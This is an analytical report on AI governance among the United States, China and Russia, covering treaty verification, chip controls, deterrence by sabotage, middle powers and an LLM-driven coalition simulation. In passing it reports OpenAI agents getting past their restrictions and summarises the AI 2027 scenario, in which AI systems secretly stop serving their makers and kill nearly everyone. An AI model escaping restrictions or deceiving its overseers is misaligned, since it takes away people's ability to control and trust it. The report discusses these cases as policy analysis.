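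Hendrycks and colleagues reject voluntary halts because armies want the very capabilities that a halt would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They were writing before the draft treaty appeared, and its detailed checks answer the second objection better than the first. Scher and his co-authors reply to several other objections:

- **A short pause might be enough, because AI could soon do the safety research itself.** They answer that early systems capable of this work might be unreliable, and that nobody should stake so much on them.
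- **Tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments.** They accept the risk but consider the alternative worse, because control of a superintelligence could otherwise rest with perhaps one to ten people.
- **A country that kept its chips could break out quickly.** They could have proposed destroying all AI chips, which might make a breakout take a decade or more. They chose monitoring to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

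They also concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign the treaty. They suggest building up to it with a joint declaration by the two leaders, then secure lines between officials and confidential yearly reports on important AI systems and data centres. Limits would come later. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps.

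### How to count chips and what inspectors would miss

Under the draft treaty, each government would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, but only in declared buildings, and they would need approval to move them.

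Inspectors could then compare the register with other evidence:

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and factory records | Most buyers, since few companies make AI chips | Smuggled chips, which Scher and colleagues put at 100,000 to 1 million H100s in China alone |
| Satellites and electricity data | Sites with about 10,000 H100s or more | Smaller sites, and what the chips are doing |
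| Visits to data centres | Whether the declared chips are there and how their owner is using them | Sites that nobody has declared or suspected |
| Chips that report their location | A chip in the wrong country | Old chips whose owners skip the software update, and chips that a government has tampered with |
| Spies, interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects that employ many people | Small teams, and research that needs few chips |

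A chip can estimate its location by measuring how long signals take to travel between it and several known landmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues say this is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

It is much harder to tell what a chip is doing. Training a large model requires much faster links between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could require slow cables in data centres that only run finished models for customers. They could also ask operators to declare their work, then rerun a sample of it to check that the results match. The proposal for a halt cites a 2024 estimate that tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or make sure the chips were switched off.

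Governments would worry that inspectors might steal secrets. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and others, suggests that an AI system could examine the code inside a data centre and report only whether the operator had complied. The paper calls the idea speculative, and the governments involved would also have to trust whoever built the AI inspector.

The danger from a hidden site depends on its size. The times below are rounded from the draft treaty's appendix. It assumes about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second per chip, twice the rate in the earlier examples. The last column applies the same rate to a run of 10²⁶ calculations.

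| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Good | 1.2 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Poor | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Very poor | 2 years | 200 years |

A hidden site with a few hundred chips would matter little if a dangerous system needed 10²⁶ calculations, but a great deal if better methods reduced that to 10²⁴. This is the best argument for the treaty's research ban, which is also its hardest part to verify. Scher and his co-authors estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them. But new ideas can come from outside that group, and a government could easily hide a small team.

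### Chips as a reward, or with a lock

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, models his proposal on the system that governs nuclear energy. Countries would first regulate their own developers, and an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that they did this properly. A third institution, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would allow only countries that passed these checks to import the best chips. Finally, the United States, its allies and leading companies would carry out the largest training runs together. He leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of this joint project.

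The system would depend on having few suppliers. Belfield writes that each type of dual-use nuclear equipment that governments control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip have one to three. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan would therefore have to join. American chip licences already come with conditions, but these mostly concern smuggling and Chinese access, and do not require buyers to train AI safely.

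China is the obvious difficulty, because each improvement at Huawei and SMIC would reduce the reward for joining. Hendrycks and his co-authors also warn that Beijing would respond if Washington built a superintelligence project that could dominate China. They were writing about an American government project, but Beijing might see an allied project in much the same way. Belfield answers that a joint project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single state or a technology company. He also says his case would be much weaker if developers no longer needed ever more computing power, or could easily train across scattered sites.

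Al Ramiah and colleagues want a system that governments could use to stop large training runs anywhere. A chip could have a built-in limit on calculations, need its digital licence renewed periodically, or connect only to approved chips. A worldwide registry would track each chip from factory to user, and governments would limit production and exports. Each mechanism would need someone to write the rule, someone to enforce it and someone to check compliance afterwards.

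Existing chips lack most of these features, and the proposal acknowledges that many of the mechanisms are not ready. Any fixed limit would go out of date as methods improve, so the proposal suggests lowering it whenever a developer reaches a given test score with less computing power than before. It does not assume that governments are willing to adopt the plan. The plan's weak point is chip manufacturing, because one country that made good chips without the controls could supply everyone who wanted to avoid the controls. China is currently the main concern.

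### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang compare the relationship between AI powers to the Cold War nuclear standoff. They argue that if one power came close to building a superintelligence that it could use to dominate the others, or might lose control of, its rivals would disable the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

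In rising order of severity, the rivals could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training data or software, launch open cyberattacks on its data centres' power and cooling, or bomb the data centres. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability *s* and leaves the racer with a payoff of 1. Racing alone is then worth 10 − 9*s* in the payoff table, which is less than 6 once *s* exceeds 44%. Deterrence by sabotage requires no signed agreement, but the threat has to be believable. The calculation also leaves out the risk that the sabotage starts a war.

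*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises two objections. Sabotaging particular projects would do little to stop progress in algorithms and chips. And if developers learned to protect themselves against hackers and spies, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors had already suggested ways to avoid the second problem. Rivals could agree not to fortify their data centres, as Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Rivals could also build the centres far from cities and let each other inspect them. Each step would be much easier with an agreement, so a sabotage regime meant to last would start to look like a treaty.

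Secrecy is another problem, because an attack that nobody notices cannot deter anyone. The three authors value covert attacks because training runs often go wrong anyway and the victim may never suspect sabotage. A government could also make the opposite mistake and take an accident like OpenAI's in July 2026 for sabotage.

The authors say they are describing threats that states can already make and how to keep those threats stable, not calling for attacks on other countries' data centres.

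### What Russia could do with few chips

Suppose the United States and China restrain themselves, while Russia stays out and has a probability *c* of building what they have given up. Joint restraint is then worth 6(1 − *c*) + 2*c*, or 6 − 4*c*, to each of them. If cheating is still worth 10 − 6*d*, restraint is worth more only if *d*, their chance of catching each other, exceeds (2 + 2*c*)/3.

- If *c* is 0, they need to catch 67% of cheats.
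- If *c* is 10%, they need to catch 73%.
- If *c* is 50%, even perfect inspection is not enough to make restraint pay.

Russia can be ignored in a race because *c* is close to zero. But during a halt, the nearly 9,000 advanced chips it reportedly received through India in 2024 would matter, because they could complete a training run at the proposed limit of 10²⁴ calculations in under three days. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would catch up in a couple of years. That competitor might well be a company in Europe or the Gulf rather than in Russia.

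Russia could also matter in ways that do not depend on its own chips:

Russia could host chips for a company from a member country, beyond the reach of inspectors. But Russia depends on foreign chips, so if Washington and Beijing both kept track of their factories, only smuggled chips would reach it. Russia would be a dangerous host mainly if one of the two governments secretly helped it.

Russia could buy or steal a model instead of training one. Limits on training would not stop it from running a stolen model, which takes few chips, and the longer the race lasts before a halt, the more capable that model will be. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached level three of RAND's five security levels, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Hendrycks and his co-authors think it implausible that companies could keep out the best state hackers.

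Russia can veto any binding resolution of the UN Security Council. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN expert group that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which ended the group's work. A similar veto would matter if Washington and Beijing wanted the Council to order sanctions on another country's AI project, but much less if they enforced the rules by refusing to sell chips.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), Russia would count as a great power in AI, because any rival that can sabotage an AI project can help deter it. Russia has skilled hackers and thousands of nuclear warheads, so it could threaten other countries' data centres even if it had none of its own.

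### What the nuclear powers settled first

In nuclear arms control, the largest holders usually agreed first and the others joined later, if at all. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. China and France refused to join and later tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union then drafted most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, but China and France did not join until 1992.

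The United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited things they could check. They left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty because these were hard to detect, and in 1972 they froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. The thresholds in the proposed AI halt were also chosen partly because they could be checked.

On this precedent, the United States and China could start without Russia, since they held about 90% of known AI computing power in early 2025. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea left it and built a bomb. The system survived because a few dozen warheads did not offset the thousands held by Washington and Moscow. Scher and his co-authors think a single superintelligence built by an outsider would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. If they are right, the United States and China could not wait 22 years for the next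 powers to join, as happened with the NPT. A wait that long might be acceptable if a latecomer's system would be only one among several.

The nuclear powers also had an easier starting point. By 1972 the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly comparable, so both could accept similar limits. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, Moscow rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The United States has far more AI computing power than China, and the drafters admit that their treaty would give up this lead. Unequal limits might suit Washington better but would probably not last. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller battleship fleet than Britain's or the United States', but it had left the treaty by the end of 1936.

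A treaty can also end after decades of cooperation, as New START did in February 2026. This matters more for AI because the proposed halt could last for decades.

### Calls to pace development in 2026

AI companies began 2026 by moving away from unilateral promises. In February Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Companies face much the same incentives as the two governments, since one that stops alone falls behind.

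On 12 September, after the summer's accidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match the commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

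Employees were often blunter than their bosses. NDTV reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had quit, warning that AI could kill everyone. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that the New York City Council heard from current and recent employees of AI companies on 5 October.

In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had again got past their restrictions. It promised not to resume until it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause was OpenAI's own decision, and other companies were free to continue training.

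On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. As of early October 2026, Amodei's second and third steps were still proposals. American companies would need their government's help with the third, because they cannot negotiate limits for China or inspect Chinese data centres themselves.

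## Five possible alignments and what each would do to AI rules

Three states can group themselves in five ways. All three can align, any pair can leave out the third, or each can stand alone. If they stand alone but keep meeting, they form a concert of powers, which is roughly where China, Russia and the United States were at the start of December 2026. The grouping would decide which governments control AI chips, what happens to export controls and who gets computing power. It would also affect what inspectors could verify, who could break out by building what others had given up, and how the rest of the world would respond.

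### A three-way bloc

Based on figures for early 2025, a bloc of all three powers would hold about nine-tenths of known AI computing power. To have a common policy towards outsiders, the three governments would have to stop restricting chip sales to one another and agree on who else could buy. Russia, which has the fewest chips, would gain the most for its size.

The bloc would still not own TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Beijing would presumably want Washington to stop protecting Taiwan, and an American president who agreed would lose the trust of Japan and South Korea. The Dutch and Japanese governments could hold back chipmaking machines and spare parts, at great cost to their own companies.

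The three could open their data centres to one another's inspectors, but they would have little reason to share the findings with other states. The greatest danger would be a break-up. Washington can cancel a licence but cannot recall chips already sold, so China and Russia would leave the bloc with far more computing power than they had when they joined. An American government that doubted the bloc would last would refuse to sell the chips, and without those sales the three would hardly be a bloc on AI.

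### A concert without binding rules

In a concert, each government keeps its own export controls and uses them to bargain, as Washington already does. Computing power goes to companies with money and a licence, and most of those are American. Allies find it hard to plan around such a policy. According to *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), a study by the Brussels think tank CERRE, it is unclear whether Washington uses the controls mainly to protect security, raise revenue or help its industry.

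The governments in a concert would not have promised to limit their AI, so they would have no limits to break, and each could verify only what the others chose to reveal. But a concert could make accidents less likely. In the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral* (2026), Bonnie Glaser considers talks on nuclear risk much more achievable than cuts in warheads, and suggests that they could cover crisis communication and the dangers of new technologies. AI in missile warning systems would fit that agenda, and the talks would include Russia, which is not part of the American-Chinese talks on AI.

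Yauheni Preiherman, who directs a foreign policy institute in Minsk, argues that trouble is inevitable when the strongest states have no effective way to reconcile their interests. For that reason he supports the idea behind the reported Core Five, but he doubts that it would work better than the UN Security Council or the G7.

Other states respond to a concert by hedging. During the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to Reuters, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed with Xi to extend a tariff deal until 2028, and Beijing added Canadian goods worth C$400 million to it. Japan's relations with China were too poor for a similar deal, so its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, looked for new mineral suppliers in South-East Asia and agreed to work more closely with South Korea.

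### Washington and Beijing set the rules

The United States and China could agree on rules for the most capable AI while disagreeing about everything else. This would be a condominium over AI, because their rules would bind states that had no part in writing them.

Washington and Beijing would then both use export controls to try to keep unmonitored chips from everyone, rather than Washington using them to keep the best chips from China. Chinese companies might get American chips in return for inspections. The two governments would bargain hardest over their shares of computing power, since a freeze at the proportions of early 2025 would leave the United States with five times as much as China.

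Most detailed verification plans assume an agreement between the United States and China, because those two governments could count most of the world's AI chips between them. One of the two would be the most likely to break out of the agreement. All other countries together had only about 10% of known AI computing power, so even by pooling all of it they would need about seven and a half months to complete a training run that took every American chip one month. They could still catch up if the United States and China stopped for years. Russia could also hack, steal models or use its UN veto. Some outside countries would join to keep their access to chips, and others would demand a vote.

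### Washington and Moscow against Beijing

If the reverse Kissinger succeeded, American controls on China would tighten and those on Russia would loosen. Russian companies could rent and buy American chips, but Russia would add nothing to the chip supply.

This alignment could also weaken the controls on China. They depend heavily on the Netherlands, where people are especially bitter toward Russia. In 2014 a Russian missile fired from separatist territory in Ukraine shot down a Malaysian airliner and killed 196 Dutch citizens. The Dutch government would have to keep giving up sales to China for an American president who was rewarding Russia. China could also respond by withholding rare earths.

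American and Russian officials have decades of experience inspecting each other's missile bases, but inspecting Russia's few AI chips would achieve little if China's data centres stayed closed and China remained free to build whatever it could. At Shenzhen, Washington did not appear to be pursuing a US-Russian alignment without China. Eyal (2026) writes in *Trump-Xi-Putin summit* that Moscow and Beijing had expected the United States to try to split them, but Trump "did nothing of the kind" and was friendly to both.

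### Moscow and Beijing against Washington and its allies

This alignment is close to how things stood at the end of 2024. The United States and its partners would control nearly every step of chipmaking outside China, and China would rely on Huawei and SMIC. Washington would tighten its controls, probably starting with the bills now before Congress. Two separate pools of computing power would form, and Russia would be a junior customer in the Chinese one.

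Allies would have more influence over AI rules in this case than in any other, because Washington would need their machines and factories. The United States and its allies could together require safety checks from every buyer of their chips, as Belfield proposes. Based on early 2025 figures, such rules might cover up to 85% of computing power, but none of China's own. Allied inspectors would have to monitor Chinese projects from outside, with satellites and spies, and each side would have a strong reason to race.

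States with ties to both sides, such as India and the Gulf monarchies, would face pressure to choose. Europe has been moving towards the American side on chips. In June 2026 the EU was about to join Pax Silica, the American-led declaration on chip supply, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*.

### The five cases side by side

| | Three-way bloc | Concert | US and China set rules | US and Russia against China | Russia and China against the US and allies |
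|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who controls chips** | The three jointly, except the factories | Each government separately | Washington and Beijing | Washington and any allies that stay; China its own | Washington and its allies; China its own |
| **Export controls** | End among members; joint controls on others | Stay national and change with the bargaining | Target unmonitored chips instead of China | Tighter on China, looser on Russia | Tighter on both |
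| **Who gets compute** | Members first | Companies with money and a licence | Both countries, then states that accept inspection | Mostly American companies; some for Russia | Two separate pools |
| **What inspectors could verify** | Members' sites, with little shown to others | Only what each government volunteers | Chip stocks and large training runs | Russia's few chips | Allied sites; China from outside |
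| **Who could break out** | Any member, with chips it bought in the meantime | Nobody has promised to hold back | Either of the two, then others if the halt is long | China, which has promised nothing | China, which has promised nothing |
| **What outsiders would do** | Build their own supply or hold back machines | Hedge | Join, protest or demand a vote | Europe would pull away | Choose a side or try not to |

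### The quickest route to limits, and its price

A deal between great powers needs few signatures. Suppose each government independently has a 95% chance of accepting a given limit on AI. The chance that two both accept is about 90%. For 20 it is 36%, and for all 193 members of the UN it is about one in 20,000. Governments influence one another, so the real odds for a large group are better, but each extra party slows the negotiations. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and still have no treaty.

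A joint halt also answers a common objection to stopping alone. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). The paper uses game theory to analyze when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's interest, depending on each side's capacity, the size of the winner's advantage and uncertainty.

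The drawback is a concentration of power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explains why foreign governments would worry if the United States alone had AI that outperformed people at most mental work. Such a system might undermine nuclear deterrence. If a second country had one too, other states would have some protection as long as the two competed, but very little if they cooperated. The paper's remedies include instructions that require an AI system to respect other countries' sovereignty, and hardware that prevents it from having certain abilities. A foreign government would still have to trust that nobody had changed the instructions.

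Concentration could be dangerous inside the two countries too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites research on how exclusive access to advanced AI could help a small group seize power. A secretive agreement between Washington and Beijing would make that access more exclusive.

States outside the deal already have reason for concern. In June 2026 the United States stopped foreign governments, companies and individuals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*. The nuclear precedent is also discouraging. The nuclear powers promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate towards disarmament, but they still have thousands of warheads. In 2017, 122 governments lost patience and adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

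The strength of the objection depends on what the two powers limit. A cap on the largest training runs would at first restrict mainly American and Chinese companies, since few others can afford such runs. A rule about who may own large numbers of chips would restrict everyone else immediately. A deal could begin with a cap and postpone ownership rules until other states have votes.

Some cooperation doesn't require a deal. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), joint research on AI safety might succeed even if attempts at restriction fail, and bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums would be a useful first step.

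### What middle powers have proposed

Middle powers, which rank below the top three but still have significant money, technology or votes, have responded mainly by proposing rules and pooling computing power. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Carney urged them not to be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues, *Carney’s Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI*, 2026). Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres. The next month the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, called for cooperation on AI without the United States and China (ThePrint, *In Delhi for AI Summit, Dutch PM Schoof calls for global collaboration*, 2026).

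Their main joint text on rules is the non-binding *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September. Its endorsers ask companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluations, and ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems reach certain thresholds, which the text does not define. Twenty-two leaders had endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France had not.

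Stubb would prefer a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he is keeping other options open because Trump distrusts the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre hopes that the G7 and G20 will take up the subject. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and has promised to lead on a global AI agreement, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Canada has suggested a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot force them to act.

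The other response is to share hardware. In October 2026 Canada joined the EU's shared supercomputer network, which includes 14 supercomputers and 19 "AI factories", according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. Canada's own public AI supercomputer will cost C$890 million. The EU hopes to raise €30 billion, mostly from private investors, for seven much larger data centres, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*.

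Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) compares this with the more than $700 billion that five American companies expected to invest in 2026, much of it in AI. The European plan is about a twentieth of that, spread over several years. Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match this spending and advises concentrating on uses where security and legal control matter more than cost. The Paris Peace Forum's *A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development* is more hopeful. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and argues that these countries could still build competitive models together if they hurry.

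Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, is sceptical of much of this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) summarises him as arguing that middle powers' domestic rules were never likely to constrain frontier developers much and are now counterproductive, and that the urge for independence could leave these states on a "permanent periphery". Clubic reports that he counts shared computing among the more obvious forms of cooperation but says Europe and Canada will still depend on American clusters. Many of these states appear to agree with him, since EU governments planned to buy American chips while promoting European ones.

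### Chip machines as a bargaining tool

Middle powers' strongest tool is their place in the chip supply chain. Chatham House recommends that they specialise until they are as indispensable as the Dutch company ASML. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) writes that ASML's machines could serve as a "weapon" to cut any country off from advanced chips. Japan has similar power because its companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers put on silicon.

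A Dutch embargo would limit next year's expansion much more than this year's output, because chip factories could keep running their existing machines until they needed parts or repairs. A photoresist embargo would work much faster, since factories use up the coating.

The Netherlands and Japan have used this tool against China, largely at Washington's request, but never against the United States. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so Washington could stop their production in retaliation. Both countries also rely on American protection. Their influence therefore depends on how much Washington wants their help, and would be weakest if Washington and Beijing made a deal and no longer needed it.

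The Netherlands has also faced retaliation for acting against China alone. In September 2025 its government issued an order to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended the order within two months.

Some writers want middle powers to go much further. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement among them to jointly deter anyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence. It argues that a middle power allied to a superpower has little control over extinction risk and can only hope that the superpower respects its independence afterwards. The argument is reasonable, but the coalition would need to threaten the superpowers that protect its members.

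### Which coalitions form in a simulation

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, had AI language models play governments and companies in the dispute over the American chip controls of October 2022. There were 13 actors. By the paper's description, four were American, four were Chinese, and the other five were the toolmakers of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, TSMC, the EU, India and Taiwan. Russia had no part. The researchers gave each actor a profile drawn from public records, such as company filings and trade data, and then ran six rounds:

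1. Each actor named the move it would make alone.
2. It proposed joint action to partners it chose, such as a shared factory or fund.
3. The partners accepted, rejected or made a counter-offer, and every accepted proposal counted as a coalition.

The actors formed 77 coalitions, and none included both an American and a Chinese member. The American group planned factories and supply agreements that excluded China, while the Chinese group planned Chinese chip funds. The actors in between joined the American group. When the researchers required every actor to include a rival partner, 37 of 72 coalitions had both American and Chinese members. Those deals covered older chips, a class of weaker chips that both sides could verify, and a truce that traded market access for an end to retaliation, but none covered the most advanced chips.

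Chance does not explain the result. With four actors on each side, 16 of the 78 possible pairs cross the line, so random pairing would have produced about 16 such coalitions in 77. But both models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, learned from text that runs to about 2024 and describes years of rivalry between the two countries, and they may simply have repeated it. The researchers themselves call the contrast between the two runs "a property of the instruction rather than an emergent finding".

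The researchers could check predictions of whether a policy helps or harms a given actor. On these, simulated actors that exchanged messages scored 0.70 out of 1, while a single model that saw all the information at once scored 0.77. In another case, the simulation paired Nvidia with Microsoft, when in reality several companies had made separate pledges to one government programme. The team is also holding 68 forecasts about pending measures until the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Those will be a fairer test of its methods, but not of the coalitions.

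Real events have already departed from the first run. The October 2025 truce resembled the one the simulated actors reached only when told to, and it followed a trade fight that a profile built for October 2022 could not include. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that blocs are the default on chips, and no evidence about a three-way alignment.

### Great-power deals in published scenarios

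The best-known scenario with such a deal is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. Washington and Beijing reach an agreement in both of its endings.

In one ending, the two countries keep racing until 2029, when their AI systems negotiate a peace. The governments let a new system, which both sides' AIs designed, enforce it. Those AIs had secretly stopped serving their makers, and in 2030 the new system kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, American developers slow down, build systems they can trust, and make a treaty with China in 2028. Humanity survives, but a small American committee holds enormous power.

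In both endings of *AI 2027*, the deal comes after superhuman AI exists, when the governments can no longer check the systems that advise them. If that is right, an agreement in the next year or two would be worth much more than a stronger one in 2029. But the scenario is invented, so neither ending shows that a deal is likely. GPS-Bench also used *AI 2027* as a minor source for its actors' profiles, so the scenario and the simulation are not independent evidence.

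Other writers expect a deal only after one side has won. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a version in which a coalition of democracies led by the United States reaches superintelligence first. The coalition then offers other states non-interference and a share of the benefits if they agree not to build their own. China would have to accept permanent inferiority, and it would have strong reason to disrupt the project before it succeeded.

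### How long any alignment could last

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (HeadTopics, *Trump, Xi, and Putin Hold Historic Trilateral Summit in Shenzhen*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Trump's term ends two years later. Analysts said the summit had exposed the limits of his personal diplomacy (AsiaOne, *Trump's personalised diplomacy hits its limits with 3-way summit*, 2026).

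A Democratic Congress could not stop Trump from talking to Xi or Putin, but it could hold hearings, withhold funding and try to write chip controls into law. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Trump could avoid that vote with an executive agreement, but a successor could cancel it, as Trump did in 2018 with Barack Obama's nuclear deal with Iran. Beijing knows that an executive agreement, though quicker than a treaty, is easier to reverse.

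An American partnership with Russia would be the most vulnerable to a change of president, since the Senate passed its latest sanctions bill overwhelmingly. A US-China agreement on AI would face less opposition in principle, but both parties in Congress want tighter chip controls and would resist an agreement that gave China better chips. The rivalry between the American and Chinese-Russian sides depends least on any one leader, because it existed before Trump returned to office.

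Putin is 74 and Xi is 73, and neither has an obvious successor. By American life tables, the chance that at least one of two men of those ages dies within five years is roughly 30%, though leaders get much better medical care than most people. China's Communist Party is due to hold its next congress in autumn 2027, where Xi could begin a fourth term as party leader or show signs of preparing a handover. A new leader in either country might keep the partnership, since the economic and strategic reasons for it would remain, but the personal understandings with Trump would probably end.

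### Signs to watch

Analysts of the Shenzhen summit have mostly avoided dated forecasts, but several deadlines will give evidence within months.

| Case | Signs that would point to it | Dates that could bring evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way bloc | Washington ends chip controls on both China and Russia; the three adopt a joint list of restricted exports | None set |
| Concert | The three name delegations for the nuclear dialogue; they hold a second summit | None set |
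| US and China set AI rules | The two publish common testing standards, let inspectors into data centres or agree on a limit | G20 summit in mid-December 2026; end of the trade truce on 10 January 2027 |
| US and Russia against China | Washington licenses advanced chips for Russian buyers; Moscow stops sharing military technology with Beijing | End of the American pause on diesel sanctions in April 2027 |
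| Russia and China against the US and allies | The truce collapses; Huawei sends Russia large numbers of chips; China signs for the Power of Siberia 2 pipeline at a price Russia likes | End of the truce on 10 January 2027; deadline for foreign data centres with Chinese customers in mid-February 2027 |

A longer trade truce would fit both a concert and a joint US-Chinese regime, so by itself it would be little help in distinguishing them. Inspectors in a data centre would be much better evidence of a joint regime, while a second summit that again produced only a declaration would suggest a concert.
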